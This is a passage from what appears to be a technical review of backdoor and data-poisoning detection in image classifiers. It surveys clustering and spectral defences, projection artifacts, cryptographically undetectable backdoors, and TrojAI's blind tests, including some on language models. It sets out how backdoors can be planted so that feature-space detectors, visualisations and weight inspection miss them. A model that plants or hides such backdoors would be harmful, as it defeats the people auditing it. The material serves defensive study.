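On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned data, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, which is worse than calling every image clean, so the success clearly came from the network's features. On traffic signs, the method made no mistakes with 15% and 33% poisoning. Chen and colleagues couldn't get the traffic-sign backdoor to work with 10% or less, so the traffic-sign results don't show how well the method detects sparse poison.

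A plot of the images by their first three principal components also showed the poisoned ones as a distinct cloud. This plot only illustrates the method, because the clustering used ten independent components. A mosaic of the images in a suspicious cluster was more useful, since it showed stop signs with notes on them under the label "speed limit". As with the marked bags that DeepView placed near the trousers, the defender could use the positions of the points to choose which images to inspect, but had to look at the images to identify the attack.

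### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a single direction in which some images of a class stand out. They subtract the class's average features R̄ from the features R(xᵢ) of each image and find the direction v in which the results vary most. The score of image i is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)².

If the defender expects at most ε poisoned images, the method removes the 1.5·ε highest-scoring images from each class and retrains the network.

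Suppose nine clean images lie at 0 along v and one poisoned image lies at 10. The average is 1, so the clean images score 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. If five of the ten were poisoned, the average would be 5 and every image would score 25. The method therefore relies on poisoned images being a minority of their class.

Rare poison is also harder to separate from clean images. Let ε now be the poisoned share of a class, below one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and poisoned groups in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that a threshold along v separates nearly all the images if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. This condition requires a distance of about 11σ at 5% poisoning and about 24σ at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work on closer groups.

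The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes. In nine of the 16 main tests, one round of removal eliminated every poisoned image. In the worst test, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining, the trigger worked on only 2.0% of test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The drawback is that the method also removes images from clean classes. With ε set to 250, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean.

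Tran and colleagues also tested the same images along a random direction, where the poisoned and clean groups overlapped heavily, and on raw pixels, where the method failed. A scatterplot with badly chosen axes can therefore hide a group that other axes would show clearly. A PCA plot of one class avoids this particular problem because its first axis is v.

### Deep k-NN and clean-label poison

Both methods rely on poisoned images standing apart from the rest of their labelled class. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied clean-label attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen image, for example an aeroplane as a frog, without a trigger. The attacker slightly alters a few images of frogs so that their features resemble those of the aeroplane. On a plot, the altered images would appear as a few frogs among the aeroplanes.

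Deep k-NN finds the k training images with the most similar features to a given image and removes the image if its label isn't the most common among them. If there are five poisoned frogs and k = 10, each one's ten neighbours include at most four other poisoned frogs, so the aeroplanes around it can outnumber them. The defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of a class.

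Against one attack on CIFAR-10, the method removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against another, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. The second attack used training sets of 500 images, five of them poisoned, so on average the method removed about 21 clean images from each set along with the five poisoned ones.

Peri and colleagues illustrate one of these sets with a plot of two classes. The horizontal axis is the line between the centres of the classes, and the vertical axis is the component of the decision boundary's weight vector perpendicular to that line. The method had removed all the poisoned images and two clean ones, which is far fewer clean images than average. The plot omits those two. The method used neighbours in the full feature space to filter the images. To find the poison from such a plot, a defender would also have to know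 which two classes to compare, and ten classes give 45 pairs.

According to the paper, the method may fail if poisoned images don't cluster near another class. It also worked less well when the attacked class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, but duplicating that class's images fixed this.

### Poisoned images that don't separate

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poisoned images requires some assumption about the data or the attack, and lists separation of poisoned and clean images in feature space as one such assumption. Qi, Xie and colleagues tested this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), using CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images per attack, about 3% of the target class. They drew a t-SNE plot of that class for each of six existing attacks and two of their own. The poisoned images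 formed a visible group in the plots for the existing attacks, but mixed with the clean images in the plots for the two new ones.

This table compares the silhouette scores with the share of poisoned images that three defences removed. SPECTRE is a later version of spectral signatures that uses more robust statistics.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
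|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small visible pattern | 0.47 | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Faint blended pattern | 0.26 | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| Different invisible trigger in each image | 0.39 | 0% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Different visible trigger in each image | 0.44 | 30.6% | 87.8% | 99.8% |
| Altered images with correct labels | 0.40 | 33.3% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Trigger for one source class | 0.29 | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% |
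| Qi and colleagues' blended attack | 0.11 | 0% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Qi and colleagues' patch attack | 0.09 | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The last two rows are counterexamples to the assumption, since these backdoors worked on 76.5% and 97.5% of test images. A supervised method given labels showing which images were poisoned could still find a plane along which the groups differed somewhat, but a defender wouldn't have those labels.

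The other rows show that a visible group doesn't guarantee detection either. Activation clustering missed every image with an invisible individual trigger, although the silhouette score was 0.39. The figures are averages over three runs, so a result near 33% probably means that the method succeeded in one run and failed in the other two. Qi and colleagues also coloured the poisoned points red, but a defender wouldn't know which points were poisoned.

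A plot of the last hidden layer can miss a group of poisoned images that stands apart at other layers. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) includes t-SNE plots of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at several depths of a network. With a patch trigger that shifted every class to the next one, the poisoned images stood apart in the early and middle layers but less so in the deep ones. With WaNet's warped images and the same class shift, they didn't stand apart at most layers.

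In the same study, activation clustering found at least 90% of the poisoned images in six of the eight single-target attacks and none in the other two. It found less than 1% in each of the 14 attacks with many targets or random labels. Chen and colleagues' digits also used the next-class arrangement, so the arrangement alone doesn't explain the failure. Activation clustering also flagged 7.3% of the images in clean CIFAR-10 data. FLARE, which combines unusual activations from all the layers, found more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of the 22 attacks, with almost no false alarms. So separation may be more common than plots of a single layer suggest, although Hou and colleagues didn't include Qi and colleagues' two attacks in this comparison.

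*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) retested both 2018 methods with a plain white patch. On chest X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, it found 91.6% at a rate of 1% and 96.0% at 5%. At 10% it found none, although the trigger worked on 97.2% of test images. The spectral score's AUROC at that rate was 0.545, close to chance.

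More poison made the attack harder to find because poisoned images made up a larger share of the target class. At 10%, the attacker moved 5,000 images into a class that already had 5,000. Tamang's program ignores any cluster with more than 35% of its class, which probably explains why clustering flagged nothing. Tamang calls the spectral method's failure unexplained, but it may follow from the formula for the score. When half a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups and both get similar scores, as in the example with five poisoned images out of ten.

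The spectral AUROC also fell on the X-rays as the rate rose, from 0.986 to 0.940 and then 0.894. Tamang ranks images within their own class, so the clean class has top-ranked images too. Even a score that placed every poisoned image at the top of the target class would reach only about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90. The measured figures are almost exactly at these limits, so the fall doesn't mean that the groups moved closer together.

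Clustering also wrongly flagged some clean images. In two of five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of the images, and in the other three it flagged none. Only the random seed differed between the runs.

Other recent tests also gave mixed results. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a reference network that is biased towards the backdoor, and a t-SNE plot of that network's features shows two clusters that can separate poisoned from clean images. The trigger was a blended pattern, the kind that activation clustering missed in both Qi's and Hou's tests, so the separation also depends on which network supplies the features. In speech models, *Where Do Backdoors Live* (2025) found no apparent cluster of poisoned samples for one attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) studied models that combine images and text, where a measure of the density around each sample caught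 at most 7% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%, barely better than guessing.

Clean sets of images can also look more divided than sets that contain triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used backdoors it had found in networks nobody had attacked. The silhouette scores of sets with and without these triggers overlapped, and many clean sets had high scores.

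### Clusters that the projection creates or hides

Even if the features are informative, the projection can misrepresent them. t-SNE begins by giving each pair of images a weight. Seen from image i, the weight of image j is

exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their features, σᵢ adjusts for crowding and the sum runs over all the other images. The method then arranges the points so that their closeness on the plane matches these weights.

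Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the weights don't change. Suppose the squared distance between two images is 1 within a group and 4 between groups, so that images in different groups are twice as far apart as images in the same group. If we add 1,000 to both squared distances, images in different groups are only about 0.15% farther apart than images in the same group, but t-SNE draws the same picture. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. A clear gap in a plot of training images is therefore weak evidence of a gap in their features.

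t-SNE can also hide groups that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, the new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so it took much of the weight that had held each group together. A PCA plot still showed both groups.

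A few unusual points can also be lost among the rest. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent users from the honest ones, while t-SNE mixed the two groups. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, however far away it is in the original data. This matters for poisoned data because an attacker may add only a few images, and they may not resemble one another.

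UMAP shared some of these faults in their tests. It drew similar clusters for real data and for a version with almost no separation, and it was unstable when all the distances were nearly equal. A single added point disturbed it less, however. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) gives the example of a widely criticised UMAP plot of human genomes coloured by self-reported race, and attributes the plot's seemingly well-defined clusters to UMAP. The paper also warns that clusters can change from one run to the next on some data, while on other data they can stay the same even though the method is fitting noise.

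The plots can still be useful. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that t-SNE recovers clusters that are already well separated, so a strongly separated group of poisoned images should usually be visible. PCA did better with the frauds, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) cites evidence that it represents clusters less accurately than t-SNE or UMAP. A defender doesn't know whether the poisoned images form a compact group or a few scattered outliers, so it makes sense to draw both kinds of plot, measure any suspected gap in the full feature space and look at the images on either side of it.

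## Mathematical limits and informed attackers

Some limits of two-dimensional views follow from the number of dimensions alone, so a better drawing method can't remove them. Others depend on the attacker, who may be able to plant a backdoor that leaves every picture unchanged or adapt an attack to a detector they know about.

### Boundaries on a random plane

Suppose the nearest decision boundary to a CIFAR-10 image is flat and 0.5 away, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An arrow of length 1 pointing straight at the boundary has a component along each of 3,072 perpendicular axes, and the squares of these components add up to 1. A random plane contains two such axes, so on average it captures 2/3,072 of the total. The part of the arrow in the plane therefore has a typical length of √(2/3,072), or about 0.026. Reaching the boundary without leaving the plane then means travelling about 0.5/0.026,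 or roughly 20.

On 90% of random planes, the boundary appears between 11 and 87 units from the image. A slice that reaches 10 units from the image in every direction has about a 2% chance of including it. A step of 20 units changes a typical pixel value by about 0.35, so noise obscures the photograph by the time the slice reaches the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general version of this in *Robustness of classifiers*. If an attacker can only move an image within a random flat slice of m dimensions, the smallest successful change is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest unrestricted one, where d is the number of dimensions of the full image space. For a plane through a CIFAR-10 image, this gives the factor of about 39 already used for church window plots. A 31-dimensional slice would reduce the factor to about 10, but it has too many dimensions to draw.

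The theorem also covers curved boundaries if they are flat enough, but this condition is very strict for a plane. With two classes and a boundary 0.5 away, a guarantee that holds with 80% probability requires the boundary to curve no more than a sphere with a radius of about 200,000. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are only 55 apart. Experiments support the formula better. Fawzi and colleagues tested four combinations of network and data set, with 1,000 images each, and the measured distances were on average within 10% of the prediction. But their smallest slices had a hundredth of the full number of dimensions, or about 31 for CIFAR-10, so applying the result to planes is an extrapolation.

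Curvature can make the estimate wrong in either direction. Suppose the wrong region is a ball with a radius of 100 whose nearest point is 0.5 from the image. Even a ball this large curves away from the image, so a random plane through the image has less than a one in four million chance of touching it. If the correct region is instead a ball with a radius of 10 and the image is 0.5 inside its surface, the boundary curves round the image and appears only about 3 away on a typical plane. A small pocket is therefore much harder to find than a flat border at the same distance, and a boundary that encloses the image is easier to find.

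The estimate also fails if someone who knows the attack chooses the plane. A plane that contains the adversarial direction shows the boundary at its true distance of 0.5, as church window plots do. Even partial knowledge can make the boundary appear much closer. If the plane captures 0.1 of the direction instead of 0.026, the boundary appears at a distance of 5.

Slices through three photographs are neither random nor chosen to show an attack. In one example, Fawzi and colleagues built a slice from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It had 228 times fewer dimensions than the image but still contained an invisible change that fooled the network. They take this to suggest that the theory holds approximately for slices that aren't quite random, although one example can't show how well the theory describes planes through photographs.

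### Why a slice misses the trigger

The same reasoning applies to triggers. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule from geometry called dimension counting. Two flat sets in general position meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. For example, two lines usually cross in a plane but not in three-dimensional space.

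A white square of 4 by 4 pixels fixes 48 of a colour image's 3,072 values, so the images that contain this square form a flat set with 3,024 dimensions. A random plane would typically meet this set only if their dimensions added up to at least 3,072. They add up to 3,026, so a random plane almost certainly contains no image with the exact square.

A single-pixel trigger on greyscale digits is an exception. The digits have 784 pixel values, and fixing one leaves 783 free. A plane has two dimensions, and 783 + 2 is more than 784, so a random plane does contain inputs with the bright pixel. But if that pixel is black in the original digit, the nearest such input is typically about 20 away, and its other pixel values differ from the original's by about 0.7 each.

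A network may respond to an imperfect copy of a trigger, but this makes the trigger only slightly easier to find. If the square covers black pixels, adding it moves the image a distance of 6.9. Moving that far in the trigger's direction on a typical random plane requires travelling a distance of about 270, which changes all the other pixel values by about five times the full brightness range. A pattern blended over the whole image is no easier to find, because the plane contains the same small share of any fixed direction, however many pixels that direction changes.

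If none of the images that define the slice carries the trigger, any sign of a backdoor in the slice must be a side effect, like the extra area that Model X-ray detects. The defender cannot learn what the trigger looks like from such a side effect.

Ordinary decision regions are much easier to find than a trigger. Fort and colleagues took random slices through CIFAR-10 training images and searched each slice for an input that the network assigned to a chosen class with at least 50% probability. They increased the number of dimensions in the slices until the search usually succeeded. For a well-trained ResNet-20, fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class. By their measure, each class region had an effective dimension above 3,000, close to that of the whole space.

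If a backdoor enlarges the target region, this search might succeed in fewer dimensions for the target class than for the others. However, Fort and colleagues didn't test backdoored models. They also found that the effective dimension depends on ordinary features of a model. It was higher for wider networks and larger training sets, and lower for networks trained on shuffled labels. A defender would again need similarly trained clean models for comparison.

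### Limits on projections

Some of this arithmetic does not apply to decision maps, because their surfaces can bend towards the data. However, Wang and colleagues note in their work on LCIP that the surfaces still have only about two dimensions. The projection that places the images on the map also has limits.

*Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* (Lui, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes these limits with two terms from search engines. Recall is the share of an image's true neighbours that the projection places near it, and precision is the share of the images placed near it that are true neighbours. The paper proves that if the data vary in more dimensions than the plot has, no projection can make both perfect throughout any region of the data. Perfect recall requires a continuous projection, which keeps neighbours together, but a continuous projection must place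 some distant points on top of each other.

They also proved that for continuous projections, the worst-case precision falls exponentially with the number of dimensions lost. The main factor in their bound is

(r/R)^(n − m),

where r is the radius within which images count as neighbours, R is the radius of the whole data set, n is the number of dimensions in which the data vary, and m is the number of dimensions of the plot. With r/R = 0.5, going from 13 dimensions to 2 gives a factor of 0.5¹¹, or about 1/2,000. Thirteen is the lowest of the estimates for handwritten digits mentioned earlier. It would be wrong to use the number of pixels for n, because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and the bound would look much more severe than it is.

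The bound guarantees only that at least one place on the plot is bad. Lui and colleagues proved a similar bound for projections computed by certain neural networks, and theirs holds for most points when the neighbourhoods are small. Their result gives a general reason to distrust a lone point of the wrong colour, because the points drawn around it may not have been its neighbours before projection.

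Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 theorem by Snoeck and colleagues that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods in almost all data sets. They also extended their own result on false clusters to every plot that t-SNE can produce. In one demonstration, they started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and obtained strikingly different plots. An attacker who controls part of a data set might therefore be able to change its plot considerably without changing the data much.

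### Backdoors that no map can show

The geometry makes a trigger hard to find on one slice. A defender can draw more slices, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors no feasible number is enough.

The definition of an undetectable backdoor involves two training procedures, an honest one and a dishonest one that also gives the attacker a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell models from the two procedures apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

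Their first theorem covers query access, where the detector can submit inputs and see the outputs but not the weights. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be altered to plant a backdoor that is undetectable through queries. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

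The proof uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. The dishonest procedure adds such a check to an ordinary classifier, which then treats part of each input as a possible signature for the rest. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid and the original classifier's answer otherwise. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many examples.

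Goldwasser and colleagues first explain the idea with a simpler check based on n secret random bits. An input chosen without knowledge of the bits has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of passing. With n = 128, the chance that any of the 200,000 inputs in a Model X-ray test would set off the backdoor is less than 10⁻³³.

A planar slice or a decision map coloured by the model's answers is a record of queries, so the theorem applies to it. The backdoored model's picture would match the original's pixel for pixel, so no score or human reader could tell them apart. Using the weights to choose a better plane wouldn't help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that even someone with the complete backdoored model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. That person might still discover the signature check by examining the network, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

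A second construction hides the backdoor from a defender who has the weights, but only for a narrow class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer of random features:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which then hide a secret direction. Adding one short vector to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which changes the answer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor, based on a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of a more common type.

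With this second backdoor, a short step in one direction takes any input across the decision boundary, which is the geometry people hope to see in pictures. Yet a defender with all the weights and training data can't feasibly detect the backdoor.

However, the key may not give the attacker much extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's. A defender who tests only whether small changes can fool the model would find that they can, but would not learn whether anyone had tampered with it.

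### Newer constructions

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks and prove a stronger kind of undetectability. In their construction, the honest and the backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Their proof requires three things:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix that reduces n values to m.
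- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values usually are in image files.

The gap between the two distributions shrinks roughly like √(m/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.01 would need 10,000 input values for every output of the first layer. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the guarantee is weak for small images.

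This backdoor also has a different effect from a trigger. It gives the attacker a secret vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output, despite being unusually far apart for inputs with such similar outputs. An attacker could use z to make the model treat two different images as alike, but not to send every image into a target class. To reveal the backdoor, a decision-region visualisation would have to show two distant inputs with suspiciously similar outputs, and it need not contain an island or shortcut.

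There is still no full proof for the trained image classifiers that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the 2022 proof doesn't cover them. That proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, but the weights of a trained network follow no known formula. For a network with several layers, a proof must also account for how the hidden signal travels from one layer to the next. Other researchers have extended the result to arbitrary networks by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its workings, but this technique is still impractical.

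*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern networks and reports that defences based on the weights were ineffective against them. Its proof covers only an idealised setting, and it states that it has none for full access to the weights. The experiments are a reason for concern, but an untried defence might still succeed.

### Ordinary poisoned models

The common backdoors from data poisoning may still be detectable despite these results. The signature construction leaves the model's answers unchanged on every input that anyone without the key can find. An attacker who poisons the training data has much less control, because ordinary training on the poisoned images can also change how the model treats other inputs. HTell's high detection rates show that these changes are often measurable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually fail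 to meet their definition, and cite the spectral defence of Tran and colleagues as the reason.

A separate theorem does apply to data poisoning, but it rules out only a detector that works against every possible attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, imagine an attacker who replaces some of N training examples with examples from another distribution. They give the detector more help than a real defender would have: the entire training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Let |X| be the number of possible examples, α the permitted probability of error, and β the permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions. When |X| is large, a detector that works for all such distributions needs roughly

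N ≥ √( β·|X|·ln(1/(2α)) ).

There are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.25, N would have nearly 3,700 digits, whereas the real training set has 50,000 images.

The theorem is less discouraging than it looks from this number, because it covers every conceivable attack and every conceivable clean distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs. It also places no limit on detection if the two distributions don't overlap at all, for example because the trigger never occurs in clean images. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker, and they say that detection can work in specific scenarios. Model X-ray assumes that the target class spreads over the slice. Users of such a detector should therefore ask whether its assumption fits the attacks they expect.

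*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which a defence is provably possible. In its game, an attacker changes a function's answer at a trigger and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which gives the defender a chance. Under these rules, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning. But under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, and neural networks are flexible enough to represent such programs.

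Another option is to remove a backdoor without trying to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change has little effect. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) also studies removal without detection and proves that, in some cases, repairing a model through queries takes as much work as learning the task again. Those cases involve functions without any structure, so the result may have little relevance to photographs.

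### What a strong detection claim implies

Unlike the theorems on backdoors, a theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) limits the detection of adversarial examples. The detector in the theorem is a classifier that can also reject an input. The detector is robust for an image at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the right class.

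Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects anything. Given an altered image, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector, and return its class if it accepts the image.
2. If it rejects the image, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts.
3. Return the class of that input.

Let x be the original image and x̂ the altered one, at most ε/2 away. The search always finds an input x′ that the detector accepts, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any such x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust up to ε, so it must give x′ the right class.

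However, the second step may take an infeasible amount of computing. Tramèr argues that the result is still a useful test of plausibility, because researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computing time on each image. The amount of training data seems to matter more.

Suppose somebody claims to recognise adversarial examples on decision maps so reliably that 90% of CIFAR-10 images are safe against changes of up to 16/255. The theorem doesn't depend on how the detector works, so the claim implies that a slow classifier exists with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255. The hardened models that *Auto-ART* tested reach at most 70.69% at that size. The claim could be true, but it would be a major advance in robust classification and would need strong evidence.

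Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Two of these detectors appeared earlier, in the tests of density and dimension. The results for Feinman and colleagues' detector implied at least 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance where the best classifier reached 36%. For the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, the corresponding figures on handwritten digits were 99% and 72%. The implied accuracies are cautious estimates because Tramèr added up the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes, even though some images may have been counted more than once.

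The relation also holds in reverse, so if a classifier is robust at ε/2, a slow detector exists that is robust at ε. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. Of those that Tramèr considered, the best classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem applies only to distance measures that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance covered by two steps is never more than the sum of their lengths. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches. It also has no bearing on whether a finished model has a backdoor. It can't be applied to an AUROC alone, because the calculation requires the false alarms and missed attacks at one threshold.

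Tramèr's main explanation for the implausible results is that most of the detectors were tested only against a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who knew how such detectors worked have often evaded them. An AUROC measured on standard attacks is therefore best read as the detector's performance against attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

Testing against an informed attacker isn't enough if the attacker is weak. One detector in Tramèr's survey was tested against attacks designed to defeat it, and seemed to work on handwritten digits with changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a "3" with a real "8". No detector can recognise such an image as altered, so the attacks in the test must have been far from the strongest possible. A convincing test of decision maps would need an attacker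 who knows how the defender draws the map and has the skill and time to keep the attack from showing up on it.

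## Blind tests, base rates and human readers

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure how often a test is right. They usually have those answers because they carried out the attacks themselves, so they also know where to look. Schulz and colleagues knew which point on their map was the adversarial ship, and Machado and colleagues knew that every point in their new batch was poisoned. A blind test hides the answers from whoever judges the visualisation.

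Establishing that a model is clean is no easier. A downloaded model comes with no guarantee, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any feasible test. Researchers therefore train their own clean models on data they trust. Even then, "clean" means only that nobody planted a backdoor, and the model may still have natural triggers.

### BackdoorBench

Papers on backdoors use different attacks, networks and poisoning rates, which makes their results hard to compare. *BackdoorBench* (2024) addresses this by running 12 attacks against 16 defences, with five poisoning rates, four network designs and four data sets. It reports 11,492 evaluations, about three-quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations. It also provides code, a leaderboard and trained models.

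The collection lets researchers test a detector on models they didn't train, as Su and colleagues did with Model X-ray. However, the test isn't blind, because the researchers know that the models they download contain a particular attack. They can also keep adjusting a method until it works on these models. A common benchmark makes comparisons fairer, but it can't show how well a detector would work when its user doesn't know whether a model has been attacked.

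### TrojAI's hidden models

TrojAI, a series of contests run by IARPA from 2020, kept hidden which models had backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives the final results. The organisers created 19,264 models for images, text, games and computer security, about half of them with backdoors. NIST ran the tests.

In the early image rounds, the organisers pasted an object such as a traffic sign onto a street scene. The trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or a filter that changed the colours of the whole picture. A model could have up to four triggers, some of which worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, the organisers also put the trigger on images of other classes and left the labels correct. Model X-ray's scores were weaker for backdoors with a single source class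 or several targets, so these models would be a demanding test of decision-region slices.

The organisers also tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. Otherwise, a detector might flag a badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes, or mistake an ordinary adversarial patch for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues write that both problems still affected the whole programme.

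Each detection round normally had three sets of models. Entrants received the training set with the answers, while NIST kept the test and holdout sets secret. In the last detection round for image classifiers, in September 2022, the training set contained 288 models and the other two contained 216 each. Entrants submitted a program, which NIST ran on machines without internet access. According to Mirzaei and colleagues, each model came with a small set of clean images from its training data. The program had to return the probability that a given model had a backdoor.

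A team could submit a new version of its program about every 12 hours and see its score on the test set. With enough attempts, the team might have tuned its program to the models in that set, so NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

The contests first scored entries by cross-entropy. If a program gives a model a probability p of having a backdoor, its penalty is −ln p when the model has one and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 per model. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 if the program answers 0.9 and 6.9 if it answers 0.999. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities without getting better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. The organisers later made AUROC the main measure, which avoids this problem.

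### What the contests found

Numerical detectors did well from the start. *Cassandra* (2020), which uses adversarial perturbations to look for backdoors, had an AUROC of 0.983 on the hidden models of a preliminary round. Later rounds had more varied triggers. In September 2022, 96 detectors from six teams met a minimum standard, with an average AUROC of 0.924. This figure excludes entries that missed the standard, so the average for all entries must have been lower.

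Testing on hidden models revealed failures that testing on the public ones would have missed. In the fourth round, one of the strongest teams submitted three programs in a row that did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set. Its next program did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. In the cases that Reese and colleagues examined, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions seem to have done little harm.

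Success in one round often didn't carry over to another. The organisers ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three rounds. One team's third-round detectors worked well on third-round models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's detectors became more general over time. A method that succeeds on hidden models may therefore still depend on how those models were made.

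The detectors' accuracy also depended on ordinary properties of the models. In the September 2022 round, they correctly judged 86.9% of the models with more than 15 classes, compared with 76.2% of those with fewer. They were also at least 20% less accurate on backdoored models without a colour-filter trigger. Many experiments on decision-region pictures use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so their models would fall into the harder group. However, the number of classes may not affect tests based on pictures in the same way.

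The choice of backdoors also affects how hard the test is. TrojAI generally included only backdoors that worked reliably, and the organisers had 28,235 models left over that were surplus or not accurate enough. They later tested detectors on language models whose triggers worked less often. The typical AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on models that answer questions about a text, but some detectors with perfect scores on large language models dropped to roughly chance in the worst case. Nobody has run the equivalent test with decision maps, and testing only on reliable backdoors might make the maps look better than they are.

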